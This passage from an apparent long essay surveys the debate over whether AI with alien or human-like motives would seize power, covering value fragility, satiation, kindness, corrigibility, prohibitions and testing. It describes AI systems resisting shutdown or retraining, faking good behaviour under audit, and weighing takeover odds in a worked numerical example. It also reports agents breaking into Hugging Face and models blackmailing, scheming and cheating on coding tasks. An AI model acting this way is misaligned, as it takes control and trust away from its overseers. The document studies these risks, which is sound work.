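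In posts from later in 2025, Byrnes tries to identify what people have that such an agent lacks. He proposes that one innate reward makes us feel good when others are doing well, and another when we think others approve of us. He believes the second helps explain why people follow norms even when nobody is watching.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued with Yudkowsky about the same gap in a chatroom conversation that they later published. Alexander observed that a child punished for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught". Most children develop at least some real aversion to stealing. He asked why an AI wouldn't do the same.

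Yudkowsky answered that the child's response depends on complicated machinery that evolution has already built. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold won't give a different species a fur coat. Likewise, he thinks a good upbringing assembles a child's morality from parts that are already there. He estimated how much of the information in the genome could specify those parts. Three billion letters of DNA, each with four possibilities, hold 750 megabytes. If 90 per cent is junk and a tenth of the rest concerns brain wiring, 7.5 megabytes remain, about as much as two or three phone photographs.

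Alexander suggested that the child might need less special machinery to learn not to steal. A five-year-old is bad at judging when he will get caught, so "never steal" works better for him than a cleverer rule. By the time he is old enough to steal successfully, the habit has stuck. Yudkowsky replied that people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats than about letters and numbers, which suggests that some social abilities are innate. But an innate talent for catching cheats doesn't show that honesty is innate, so Alexander's explanation may be partly right.

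If it is, developers might be able to train an AI to be honest while it is still too weak to cheat well, but they usually keep training it as it gets more capable. An adult who could steal without being caught may never try, whereas a system in training makes a vast number of attempts, and any successful cheating that the scorers miss will be rewarded.

Alexander also asked whether an engineer could build a network with the brain's size and structure, give it a child's experiences and get a child's morality. Yudkowsky thought the answer was plainly no, because evolution and childhood are two separate learning processes, while AI developers currently try to do the work of both with one. This is a strong reason not to expect human morality from current methods by default, but it doesn't rule out copying the relevant drives once someone understands them. Belrose and Pope find it encouraging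 that those drives must be simple. Byrnes replies that a simple solution doesn't help until someone finds it.

The objective is the main source of danger here, because the same brain-like AI with good social drives might be no worse than a decent person. The AI's power determines how much damage the wrong objective can do. Its concepts and way of learning are human-like, but its motives may be alien, since even a person without sympathy gets tired and bored and wants more than a high step count.

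### A person's values without limit

The hardest case for anyone who trusts human-like minds is a superintelligence that rearranges the galaxies to maximize what one real person would value after time to reflect. The result could be dreadful for everyone else if value is fragile.

Yudkowsky set out the idea in *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009. He claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. His first example is a mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. His second enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship without discovering anything or having a lover or friend. His third makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he was not sure that such a mind was possible.

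He anticipated the reply that any intelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless. Trying new things is useful while a mind is still looking for the best option. Once it has found one, a mind that cares only about its score has no reason to try anything else. Humans would still get bored, because evolution made us want novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky said he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't imagine, but that the wish for such variety is itself a human value. He also accepted that losing some values would do less harm than losing others. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these. Value therefore can't be fragile to every departure from human values, since such aliens could differ from us in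 many other ways.

Carlsmith looks for a more general argument, and the closest he finds is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Two sets of values can favour the same actions among ordinary options but may disagree across the far larger range of options that a superintelligence searches. If the best option by one set of values is no better than a random option by the other, optimising for the first produces a world that is worthless by the second. Carlsmith points out that this isn't a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the two sets of values stop agreeing.

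This argument also applies to humans. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless bliss or with life inside an experience machine, two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. He quotes Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about giving to charity and not stealing from the poor but diverge when people take them to extremes. A utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer might have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith asks whether such people are "paperclippers" relative to one another.

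They might agree after enough reflection, in which case fragility would not put them in conflict. Carlsmith regards this as a convenient guess that nobody has defended. Without that assumption, someone who takes fragility to its limit can trust only his present self, because reading a book or falling in love might change his values slightly. Carlsmith says the argument pushes toward this conclusion, but he does not present it as his own view or Yudkowsky's.

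He concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never all had the same values, and they get along partly because nobody has ever ruled everyone else. But a balance of power among AIs would not help people if none of the AIs cared about them and people had nothing to offer or fight with.

In this case, nearly all the danger comes from total power and unlimited optimisation. A small difference in objectives is enough to trigger it. The mind need not be strange for this to happen, though it might create a strange world.

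### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves, in a mathematical model, that leaving something out of an objective can do unlimited harm. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these features, and the robot improves its score as far as it can.

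Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of an omitted feature to gain a little of one that counts. Their second theorem is that, for any level of welfare, the person will end up below it if an omitted feature can fall far enough and a big enough change in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. The second of these conditions typically holds when each good becomes less valuable the more of it one has.

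The harm from leaving something out of an objective depends greatly on how far that thing can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being. The squares of the four scores can total at most 100, and overall value is the sum of the scores. Overall value is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality would raise those two to about 7.1 each. If the other two can't fall below zero, overall value is about 14.1, which is a serious loss but not a catastrophe.

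A simpler example shows how much partial concern helps. Suppose an optimiser must divide ten units of resources between two goods, *a* and *b*, and true value is ln *a* + ln *b*. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. The optimiser values both goods but may weight them differently. With a weight *w* on *b*, it maximises (1 − *w*) ln *a* + *w* ln *b*, so it gives *b* a share *w* of the resources. An optimiser that ignores *b* leaves it only 0.01, the least possible.

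| Optimiser's weight on *b* | Units of *a* and *b* | True value | Size of an even split with the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 10 units |
| 45% | 5.5 and 4.5 | 3.21 | 9.9 units |
| 10% | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 6 units |
| 1% | 9.9 and 0.1 | −0.01 | 2 units |
| 0% | 9.99 and 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.6 units |

The negative numbers have no special meaning, since adding the same constant to every value would leave the comparisons unchanged. The last column shows that ignoring *b* is as bad as losing more than nine tenths of the resources and dividing the rest evenly. If *b* could fall to 0.0001, true value would be −6.91, and it would keep falling without limit as *b* approached zero.

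In this example, value is fragile if the optimiser omits a good, but getting the good's weight slightly wrong loses almost no value. Even a weight of 1 per cent is much better than none, and 10 per cent preserves the equivalent of six of the ten units. Value is fragile only if a surplus of one good can't make up for a lack of the other. If true value were simply *a* + *b*, every split would be worth ten, and an optimiser that ignored *b* would do no harm.

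A little concern for *b* helps only if the optimiser values each extra unit of *a* less as it gets more of *a*. If it instead maximises 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, each unit it moves from *b* to *a* raises its score by 0.8, so it moves as many as it can and leaves *b* at 0.01, just like the optimiser that ignores *b*. Whether a slightly kind AI would spare people therefore depends on how much it values getting more of the other things it wants when it already has a lot of them.

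Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the harm. If the robot leaves the omitted features alone, raising its score can make the person better off. For example, if the world starts with three units of each good and four idle units, a robot that adds the idle units to *a* raises true value from 2.20 to 3.04. People can also keep changing the objective as they see its results. Changing the objective works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, lets people make the changes, and alters the world slowly enough for them to react. An upload running a thousand times faster than its supervisors would have nineteen subjective years to act between weekly reviews.

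The objective in this model is dangerous because it is incomplete and stays fixed. It isn't alien, since the robot pursues only things the person wants. The theorems don't show whether a trained AI's objective would omit something important, or whether the AI would optimise as relentlessly as the robot does.

### People differ without catastrophe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged value fragility in "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" (2022). She argued that people have different values and might still have them after any amount of reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, the future it chose should be no worse in expectation than one chosen by another person. She added that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went.

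A reader of Carlsmith's essay made a similar objection based on population growth. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world always made things worse for us, we should regret every increase in population. Hardly anyone thinks having eight billion people instead of 800 million is bad for this reason. The reader allowed that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

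Defenders of value fragility can reply that billions of people coexist because none of them can overpower all the rest. That is a good answer to the reader, whose examples mostly leave power widely spread, but not to Grace, who compares an AI in charge of the future with a person in charge of it. Anyone who would accept the person has to explain why an AI whose values are just as close to their own would be worse. They could reject both and still believe that value is fragile, but then they should fear human dictators for the same reason.

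Grace's argument depends on the AI's values falling within the region of human values, or close to it. An AI with no concern for anyone's experience could be outside that region even if it agreed with us about nearly everything else. Alien motives thus make catastrophe more likely, because an AI that has them is more likely to lack this concern.

### Many drives, and drives that end

People also rarely pursue one thing without limit. A hungry person stops eating after a meal, and someone who loves music doesn't usually want as many pianos as possible. If an AI had many drives like these, it might be satisfied with a modest share of the world's resources.

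Satiation would affect whether an AI tried to seize power. Suppose an AI rates its life under human control at 99 points, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. Taking over is worth the risk only if its chance of success exceeds 99 per cent. If it rates life under human control at only 1 point, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. Satiation protects people best when a takeover is risky. Carlsmith has pointed out that if a superintelligence could take over with near certainty, even a small remaining gain might tempt it.

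Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI to have complicated preferences rather than a single goal. In a passage quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a discussion of criticism by the AI company Mechanize, they say these preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Wanting many things need not make an optimiser safer, because it could want a thousand things, none of which involve living people.

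A single drive without a limit can also dominate many limited ones. Imagine an AI with twenty drives that each take one unit of resources to satisfy, plus a desire for ever more computing power. If it had a million units, it would spend twenty on the modest drives and 999,980 on computing. The AI would seem to have varied motives until it had far more resources than the modest drives require, and then it would seem single-minded.

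The critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction with stories, including a dialogue between two aliens observing Earth, instead of evidence from existing AI systems. This is a fair criticism of how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are, but the outcome they describe is still possible, even in a mind with many drives. Carlsmith asks a more useful question, which is whether developers could make an AI's desires satiate too, if satiation makes people safer.

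### Whether a little kindness would be enough

Christiano thinks an AI might care about people slightly, and that this might be enough for it to spare them. He made this argument to Soares in 2023, in comments on an essay in which Soares said that concern for all kinds of minds is a human value that AIs won't automatically share. Christiano agreed that people shouldn't take such concern for granted, but he objected to treating death as nearly certain. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent.

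He used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend at least a tiny share of one's resources on giving weaker beings what they want. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources this way. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he found it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

People would need only a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy to survive. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all of the Sun's output and reserved a millionth of it for people would give them about two thousand times as much energy as Earth receives now. That could be enough for everyone alive today, which makes this outcome very different from extinction. It could still lose most of the future's potential value, and it would be terrible for someone who had hoped humanity would settle the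 galaxies.

Yudkowsky traces kindness to our ancestors' particular history, as MIRI does with other human motives. He thinks kindness arose because our ancestors exchanged favours, lived among relatives, and understood other people partly by feeling what they felt. Christiano replied that if many separate causes each add some kindness, other minds will probably have a few of those causes too. AIs also learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward them for at least seeming kind.

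Christiano took one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped human motives before our ancestors were clever enough to see when kindness was a handicap, but developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. He thought this continued training would eliminate kindness only if being kind earned the AI less reward. That seems right, so the outcome depends partly on which behaviour developers reward.

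Soares mainly replied that an AI could care about people's preferences in many ways, most of which would go badly for us. It might grant every wish immediately, including those of teenagers with foolish philosophies, and let people ruin themselves. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we could help a young alien civilisation, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Another participant thought that an AI might, on reflection, shift its kindness to beings it liked better than existing humans.

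Christiano answered that ordinary kind people who found that others hated their help would try something else. Another reply was that a helper who feared doing harm could leave the weaker beings alone. These are good answers if the AI cares whether people object. They don't help if it cares about an imitation of human approval, or if its kindness is part of a calculation like 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, in which all the resources go to whatever it values more. Soares moved some way towards Christiano during the exchange. He became more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and change them to suit itself, which he didn't consider much of an improvement.

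These arguments suggest that a small amount of the right kind of care could save people after a takeover, but nobody has shown whether such care is rare or common. Predicting near-certain extinction therefore looks overconfident, and relying on such care would be reckless.

### How human is a maximiser?

People seldom search for the highest possible score, even on something they value. Grace argued that AIs can learn complicated human concepts without leaving out anything important, because the faces they generate have noses and look real. Soares objected that an optimiser would search for the most face-like image possible, not a typical one. One commenter showed that an image generator's most typical output was an ordinary face. Another replied that a typical essay won't satisfy someone who wants an outstanding one. But searching hard for the highest rating can go wrong, as it did with JDP's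 model that wrote "yes".

Human ambition usually falls between the two. A novelist tries to write an excellent book, but she starts from books people have written, gets tired, listens to her editor and eventually stops. If she kept every human concept but worked only to maximise a fixed measure of literary quality, she might discover that she could raise the score by altering her readers' brains. She would still understand why they objected, but that would not give her a reason to stop.

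A mind that maximises a fixed objective can therefore have human-like learning and concepts, but it lacks the human-like motives that matter for safety. Most people's desires have limits and compete with one another, and other people's objections can change them. These traits are a large part of why we can live with people whose values differ from ours. As defenders of the case for catastrophe say, a hominid-like mind without these traits could be about as dangerous as an equally powerful alien one. But the danger would come from motives unlike ours, so the example doesn't show that a mind with ordinary human motives would be equally dangerous.

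It also doesn't show that such a mind would be safe. Some human desires, such as those for status or for the victory of a cause, may have no natural limit, and power can make it easy to ignore objections. The closer a powerful person came to pursuing one such desire without restraint, the less it would matter that the person was human.

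## Whether strange motives can be safe

If restraint is what makes people safe to live with, an AI with very odd desires might also be safe, as long as it had enough restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect current methods to produce such an AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the best-known case that strange motives lead to catastrophe.

### The argument of the book

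Carlsmith reconstructs its central argument in four steps.

1. If developers build AI with anything like current techniques, it will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.

2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.

3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world, and would then optimise hard for what it wants.

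4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a world that people would find almost worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first step by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a liking for sex, which reliably led to descendants until people had condoms. Similarly, an AI might behave well while its options resemble those it had in training, then invent something it likes much better than helping people.

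They also argue that the AI won't be content with a modest share of the world. At least one of its many preferences will probably be open-ended, which is enough to make it want more matter and energy.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online supplement, rejects some readers' hope that an AI with partly human-like preferences would give people a partly good future. An AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because it could have many other reasons for acting that way. Similarly, a lodger might be charming at nearly every meal because he hopes to inherit the house.

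According to a transcript of a follow-up session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about us only very slightly to spare us. But he thought getting it to care slightly was basically the same problem as getting it to care completely. If you want a computer to run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, somebody still has to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if the right kind of care is a single complicated thing, but less well if, as Christiano suggested, kindness has many separate causes and an AI could pick up a few of them.

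Yudkowsky and Soares worry about strange drives because they expect such drives to leave out nearly everything worth having, not because they object to strangeness itself. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they describe their values as broadly cosmopolitan and call it a tragedy that AIs won't fulfil those values.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals would be the end of us unless it specifically preferred that we live happily. This version of the claim doesn't require strange drives, because an AI with quite ordinary goals could also lack that preference.

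### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith regards this argument as a special case of the older requirement that an AI's values be exactly right, which slightly flawed human values would also fail to meet. He accepts the requirement, for the sake of argument, for a superintelligence that optimises extremely hard for long-term goals.

Yudkowsky might not accept this description of the book. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he said the book doesn't rely much on value fragility because current technology is too crude to produce a near miss. He expects developers to get parts of the objective roughly right in training, then find that its maximum outside training is very far from where they hoped. This makes the book's argument less vulnerable to doubts about value fragility, but more dependent on current methods being as crude as he thinks.

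Both versions make an AI's safety depend on the world it would most like to create. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test for most of the AIs that developers need. He uses Yudkowsky's 2022 distinction between two kinds of safe AI. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, so people could safely let it shape the galaxies even if they couldn't correct it. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and doesn't take over, even though it doesn't want exactly what they want.

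A sovereign AI would have to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Even with perfect values, it would presumably take control, and people would be lucky that it used that control well. Carlsmith wants corrigible AIs, which follow instructions and do not resist retraining or shutdown, so that people stay in control. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now. They expect attempts to build it to fail too.

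Corrigibility in this strict sense isn't the only way to be safe. Most people would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. Carlsmith has also suggested an AI that acts as a conscientious objector, which would refuse to take part in something abhorrent but would not try to stop people from retraining it.

### Refusing kinds of action

Carlsmith's reply depends on the difference between wanting an outcome and refusing to do a kind of act. Suppose an accountant refuses to sign a false report, knowing her firm will replace her with someone who will sign five. If she wanted as few false reports as possible, she would sign this one and keep her job. She refuses because signing would itself be dishonest, whatever happens afterwards.

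An AI could treat instructions the same way. When its operators told it to shut down, it would do so because that follows the instruction. But an AI that wanted to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't obey any more instructions once it was off.

Customers will also want AIs that pursue results over years, and Carlsmith grants that such AIs will need some long-term aims. But an AI told to increase a company's profits over ten years might plan that far ahead only because the instruction requires it. He compares this AI to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it. Other copies of the AI would have different instructions. Some jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need hardly any long-term aims. There is also little commercial demand for an AI that cares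 about the distant future of the universe.

A reader of the essay objected that developers are working towards agents that act for people over longer and longer periods. That seems right, and ten years is plenty of time for power to be useful. The reply must therefore depend on AIs' refusals being stronger than the incentives that long-term goals create, rather than on AIs having short-term goals.

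Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will act as though they maximise one consistent utility function, because otherwise they could be exploited. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and three pence less. If refusing to lie made an AI's preferences inconsistent in this way, a clever AI might get rid of that refusal.

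Carlsmith replies that an honest agent can have consistent preferences at any given moment. On Monday it cares about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. This may sometimes put it at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage matters. A person who wants to get ahead will usually gain more from a public speaking course than from removing small inconsistencies in their preferences.

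He takes a more practical version of the worry seriously. An AI that won't break the law will sometimes earn less than one that will, so the goal of making money sometimes conflicts with the prohibition on breaking the law. The harder the AI pursues that goal, the more reliable the prohibition has to be.

### An AI with odd tastes

Carlsmith describes an AI's incentive to go rogue in terms of four quantities. Satisfaction is how much the AI likes its best option other than going rogue. Inhibition is how averse it is to what it would have to do to seize power. Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt, and ambition is how much it wants the power it could gain.

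A hypothetical AI schedules ships for a port and, through some accident of training, loves timetables full of prime numbers. It can slip a few primes into its ordinary work, which it rates at 30 points. If it controlled the world's computers, it could fill them with prime-numbered timetables, which it rates at 100. If it tried to take control and failed, its developers would retrain it to remove its love of primes, which it rates at minus 50. It also dislikes deceiving its operators, so it subtracts 40 points for any attempt that requires deceit, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

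If a deceitful attempt has a chance *p* of success, its value is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 40. When *p* is 60 per cent, that is 60 − 20 − 40, or zero, so the AI prefers to keep scheduling ships. The table starts from these invented figures and changes a few things at a time.

| Situation | Value of an attempt | Value of staying at work | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs deceit, 60% chance of success | 0 | 30 | No |
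| Needs no deceit, 60% chance | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Needs no deceit, 30% chance | −5 | 30 | No |
| Needs deceit, 99% chance | 58.5 | 30 | Yes |
| Needs deceit, 99% chance, operators allow more primes | 58.5 | 70 | No |
| Needs no deceit, 99% chance, operators allow more primes | 98.5 | 70 | Yes |

In the first row, the AI has the sort of open-ended, alien desire that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, but it still declines to take over. Carlsmith thinks they assume that taking over would have almost no downside for an AI, in which case any ambition would be enough to motivate it. For AIs of intermediate ability, he thinks people can keep the downside large, partly through security that limits what the AI can do.

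None of these results depends on the taste being strange. An AI that wanted to cure malaria instead would make the same choice in every row if the numbers stayed the same. The sums would change only if a more familiar desire came with different numbers, such as a higher value for the AI's aversion to deceit.

Some odd preferences may even be an advantage. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from a grader, which developers could arrange at almost no cost. The essay proposes satisfying such preferences as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously and satisfying them doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious.

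In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed making AIs very risk-averse, paying them for their work and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. A very risk-averse AI might prefer a guaranteed payment to a good chance of much more.

Like satiation, these measures work best while a takeover is uncertain. People also have to learn what an AI wants before they can offer it, and they may not know what to look for if the AI is very strange.

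### Cats and instructions

Carlsmith compares AIs with image classifiers to argue that strange thinking can still be reliable. A network can sort through pictures, find those that contain cats and choose one. Similarly, an AI could sort through possible actions, find those that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and choose one. Networks do the first task well on unfamiliar photographs, despite making mistakes a human wouldn't make. He expects AIs to do the second similarly well, provided the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't deceiving its developers.

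Carlsmith also imagines two AIs that behave identically in training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in a few unusual cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty might do the same for the second. Two people can disagree about whether keeping quiet about a surprise party is a lie, and you might still trust either of them with your savings. The difference between the concepts is a reason to be less sure of the second AI, but not a reason to expect betrayal.

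Recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, and Carlsmith thinks following a prohibition is more like recognition. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible. Even an AI that did look for the most schmonest action might act strangely without wanting power, since power is mainly useful for bringing about outcomes.

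So he asks pessimists to argue that corrigibility is fragile, by showing that a small change in how an AI decides, with no effect in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. It isn't enough to point out that the AI will do something odd in a situation it may never face.

This rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that catastrophe is nearly certain. But the comparison with classifiers is weaker for an AI that searches through many plans. Researchers find pictures like the altered gorilla that a classifier takes for a school bus by searching for them, and a photographer wouldn't come across one by chance. An AI working hard towards a ten-year goal is also searching, and the plans it ranks highest may include some that its prohibitions should rule out but don't.

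### Routes that the prohibitions miss

An AI that won't take over by lying may find a similar plan that involves no lies. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith accepts it as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. Developers can't solve it by listing forbidden acts, because there may be harmful acts nobody has thought of.

Suppose a prohibition has a 99 per cent chance of covering each harmful route, independently of the others. If there are ten routes, the chance that it covers them all is about 90 per cent. With a hundred routes it is 37 per cent, and with five hundred it is below 1 per cent. Real routes are not independent, and an AI that understood the reason for the prohibition might reject all of them together. But the example shows why Carlsmith wants both security that reduces the number of routes and motives that reject them.

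Familiar motives don't remove this problem. Carlsmith points out that if the classic argument is right, even an AI with perfectly human ideals of virtue would find a virtuous way to take over. But foreign concepts make the gaps harder to find, because people can't rely on their own sense of what counts as a lie.

The other big problem is how much weight to give a prohibition. If it has too little, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, as the port's AI did when success was nearly certain. If the AI cared more about not lying than about everything else, it might refuse to tell a passenger that a train leaves at nine, in case the train was late. Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that developers will have to find a balance.

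A prohibition can also fail in other ways. An AI that won't lie might build another AI that will. Or it might come to think about the world in new terms, so that its old concept of lying no longer applies to anything it does.

*An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A motive to refuse one kind of act can therefore hold under pressure, but may not extend to other kinds.

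A critic of Carlsmith's essay argued that his approach builds a conflict into the AI between its planning and its prohibitions. The critic suggested that people hold norms deeply because they find it rewarding to think of themselves as good. On this view, an AI trained mainly to achieve results would hold its norms only superficially, and might learn to think disobedient thoughts that its monitors couldn't interpret.

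Pachocki describes a similar weakness in some current methods. If developers train a model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend its thoughts to suit those objectives, even if its thoughts seemed well aligned beforehand.

The critic would prefer an AI whose main goal is to empower the person in charge. Such an AI would accept instructions and correction because doing so served its goal, which would remove the conflict. But it would again be optimising for an outcome, and a slightly wrong idea of empowerment could do far more harm as a goal than a slightly wrong idea of lying does in a rule against lying.

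### Predicting a strange mind

Even if an AI's strange motives are safe, people need a way to know this before they give the AI real power. Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions where it has no chance to go rogue. Second, they make sure it isn't faking good behaviour. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict what it will do when it does have the chance to go rogue. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in his series, argues that success at the first two steps would make the third much easier.

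Strange motives cause trouble mainly in the middle two steps. An odd drive might give an AI a reason to fake good behaviour. Even if the AI didn't fake anything, its odd drives would make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the change in situation will be enormous, because a superintelligence will constantly have options it never had in training. Carlsmith finds this plausible but thinks developers could avoid it by making an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with more. That way, they would be testing the same mind they were about to rely on.

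A second critic doubted that such tests would reveal much. An AI that only wants reward can be expected to work well while it can't escape human control and to behave badly once it can. The hospital AI that scored plans by ratings was likewise honest only under a strict auditor. Tests can detect this pattern only if they convince the AI that it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

Repeated testing can also establish only so much. An AI that failed once in every thousand cases on average would pass 3,000 independent tests in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. Passing them all is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI's failure rate is below one in a thousand, but only for cases like the ones tested. We can partly predict how a person will behave in new cases from what we know of other people, but for a strange AI we would need a theory of how its behaviour carries over to them.

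Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of this kind, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, but he says this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. These problems would also make it harder to oversee a human-like AI, but people might have a better chance of guessing what its written reasoning left out.

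### The anthropomorphic dilemma

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set out a dilemma in 2023 in which human-like AI has its own danger. An AI that works like a human, in his sense, has to share most of whatever produces human-level ability, rather than traits such as anger or slowness at arithmetic. He presumes that researchers mostly don't yet understand what produces that ability.

If an AI does share it, he expects fairly simple changes to make the AI far more capable. If it could hold more ideas at once, it could combine each one with many others. Ten thousand copies could adopt one scientist's most productive habit of thought. The AI could also learn from the results of many careers, whereas a person has only one in which to discover which lines of research succeed.

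This would leave people little time to correct mistakes, but the danger depends on the AI's motives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, provided they have good social motives.

Benson-Tilsen thinks we lose our usual way of understanding minds if the AI doesn't work like a human. When a neighbour sets off for the shop, we can guess what he will do because shops and money mean much the same to us as to him. We have no similar thought of our own to help us understand one that gets its meaning from the rest of an alien mind. We could still learn the AI's habits by watching it, but Benson-Tilsen expects those habits to change when it starts using its abilities in new ways.

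Benson-Tilsen mentions one way an AI with strange motives might be safe. Laws, negotiations and proofs can constrain behaviour even when we don't understand what produces it, much as two traders can keep a contract without understanding each other's religion. Carlsmith's prohibitions would constrain an AI in this way. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could specify such constraints for a mind that keeps growing, unless they understood what drives it. Carlsmith's plan to test each AI at a fixed level of ability is one answer, though it would be hard to apply to an AI that keeps learning while it works.

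The two dangers can also occur together, since an AI may be human-like in some ways and not in others. It could think enough like us to improve very quickly and still have motives that nobody could interpret.

### What gets worse with strangeness

Strangeness makes an AI harder to predict and oversee, and so harder to trust. It doesn't create the incentive to seek power, which any long-term goal can provide, and it doesn't affect how many copies of an AI can run or how fast they think. It also doesn't determine whether an AI gives a prohibition enough weight, although people would find that harder to judge in a strange mind.

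The loss of trust matters even if the AI is safe. Suppose two AIs pass the same tests and would both behave well with more power. If people understand only one of them, they have good reason to rely on that one and would be taking a risk by relying on the other. An AI can also seem more familiar than it is. People would probably be wary of an AI that openly loved prime numbers, but they might trust one that talked like a friend even if it didn't deserve it.

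Carlsmith is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about AIs with strange drives, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such AIs once they are smarter than people. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will help researchers learn to build less alien ones before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he also argues that it is important for AIs to do philosophy as people do.

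Another reader pointed to the word "anyone" in the book's title. One developer's success with corrigible AI wouldn't stop another from building something worse, and some people might want a sovereign AI to prevent that. Carlsmith answers that corrigible superintelligences could help people deal with this threat, perhaps by enforcing limits on AI development. That would work only if careful developers built superintelligence before less careful ones did.

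## What misbehaviour in current AI systems resembles

Much of the dispute about alien minds concerns systems that nobody has built. But AI systems that millions of people use already cheat, flatter and lie, and the goals they seem to pursue in doing so are some evidence about the kind of mind that training produces.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this evidence counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. They object that the book relies on stories, and say the closest it comes to data is a list of six cases in its online supplement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. Several models chose to kill a person in an invented scenario to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic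 after an update. Chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think the list looks just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour in every case is distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person.

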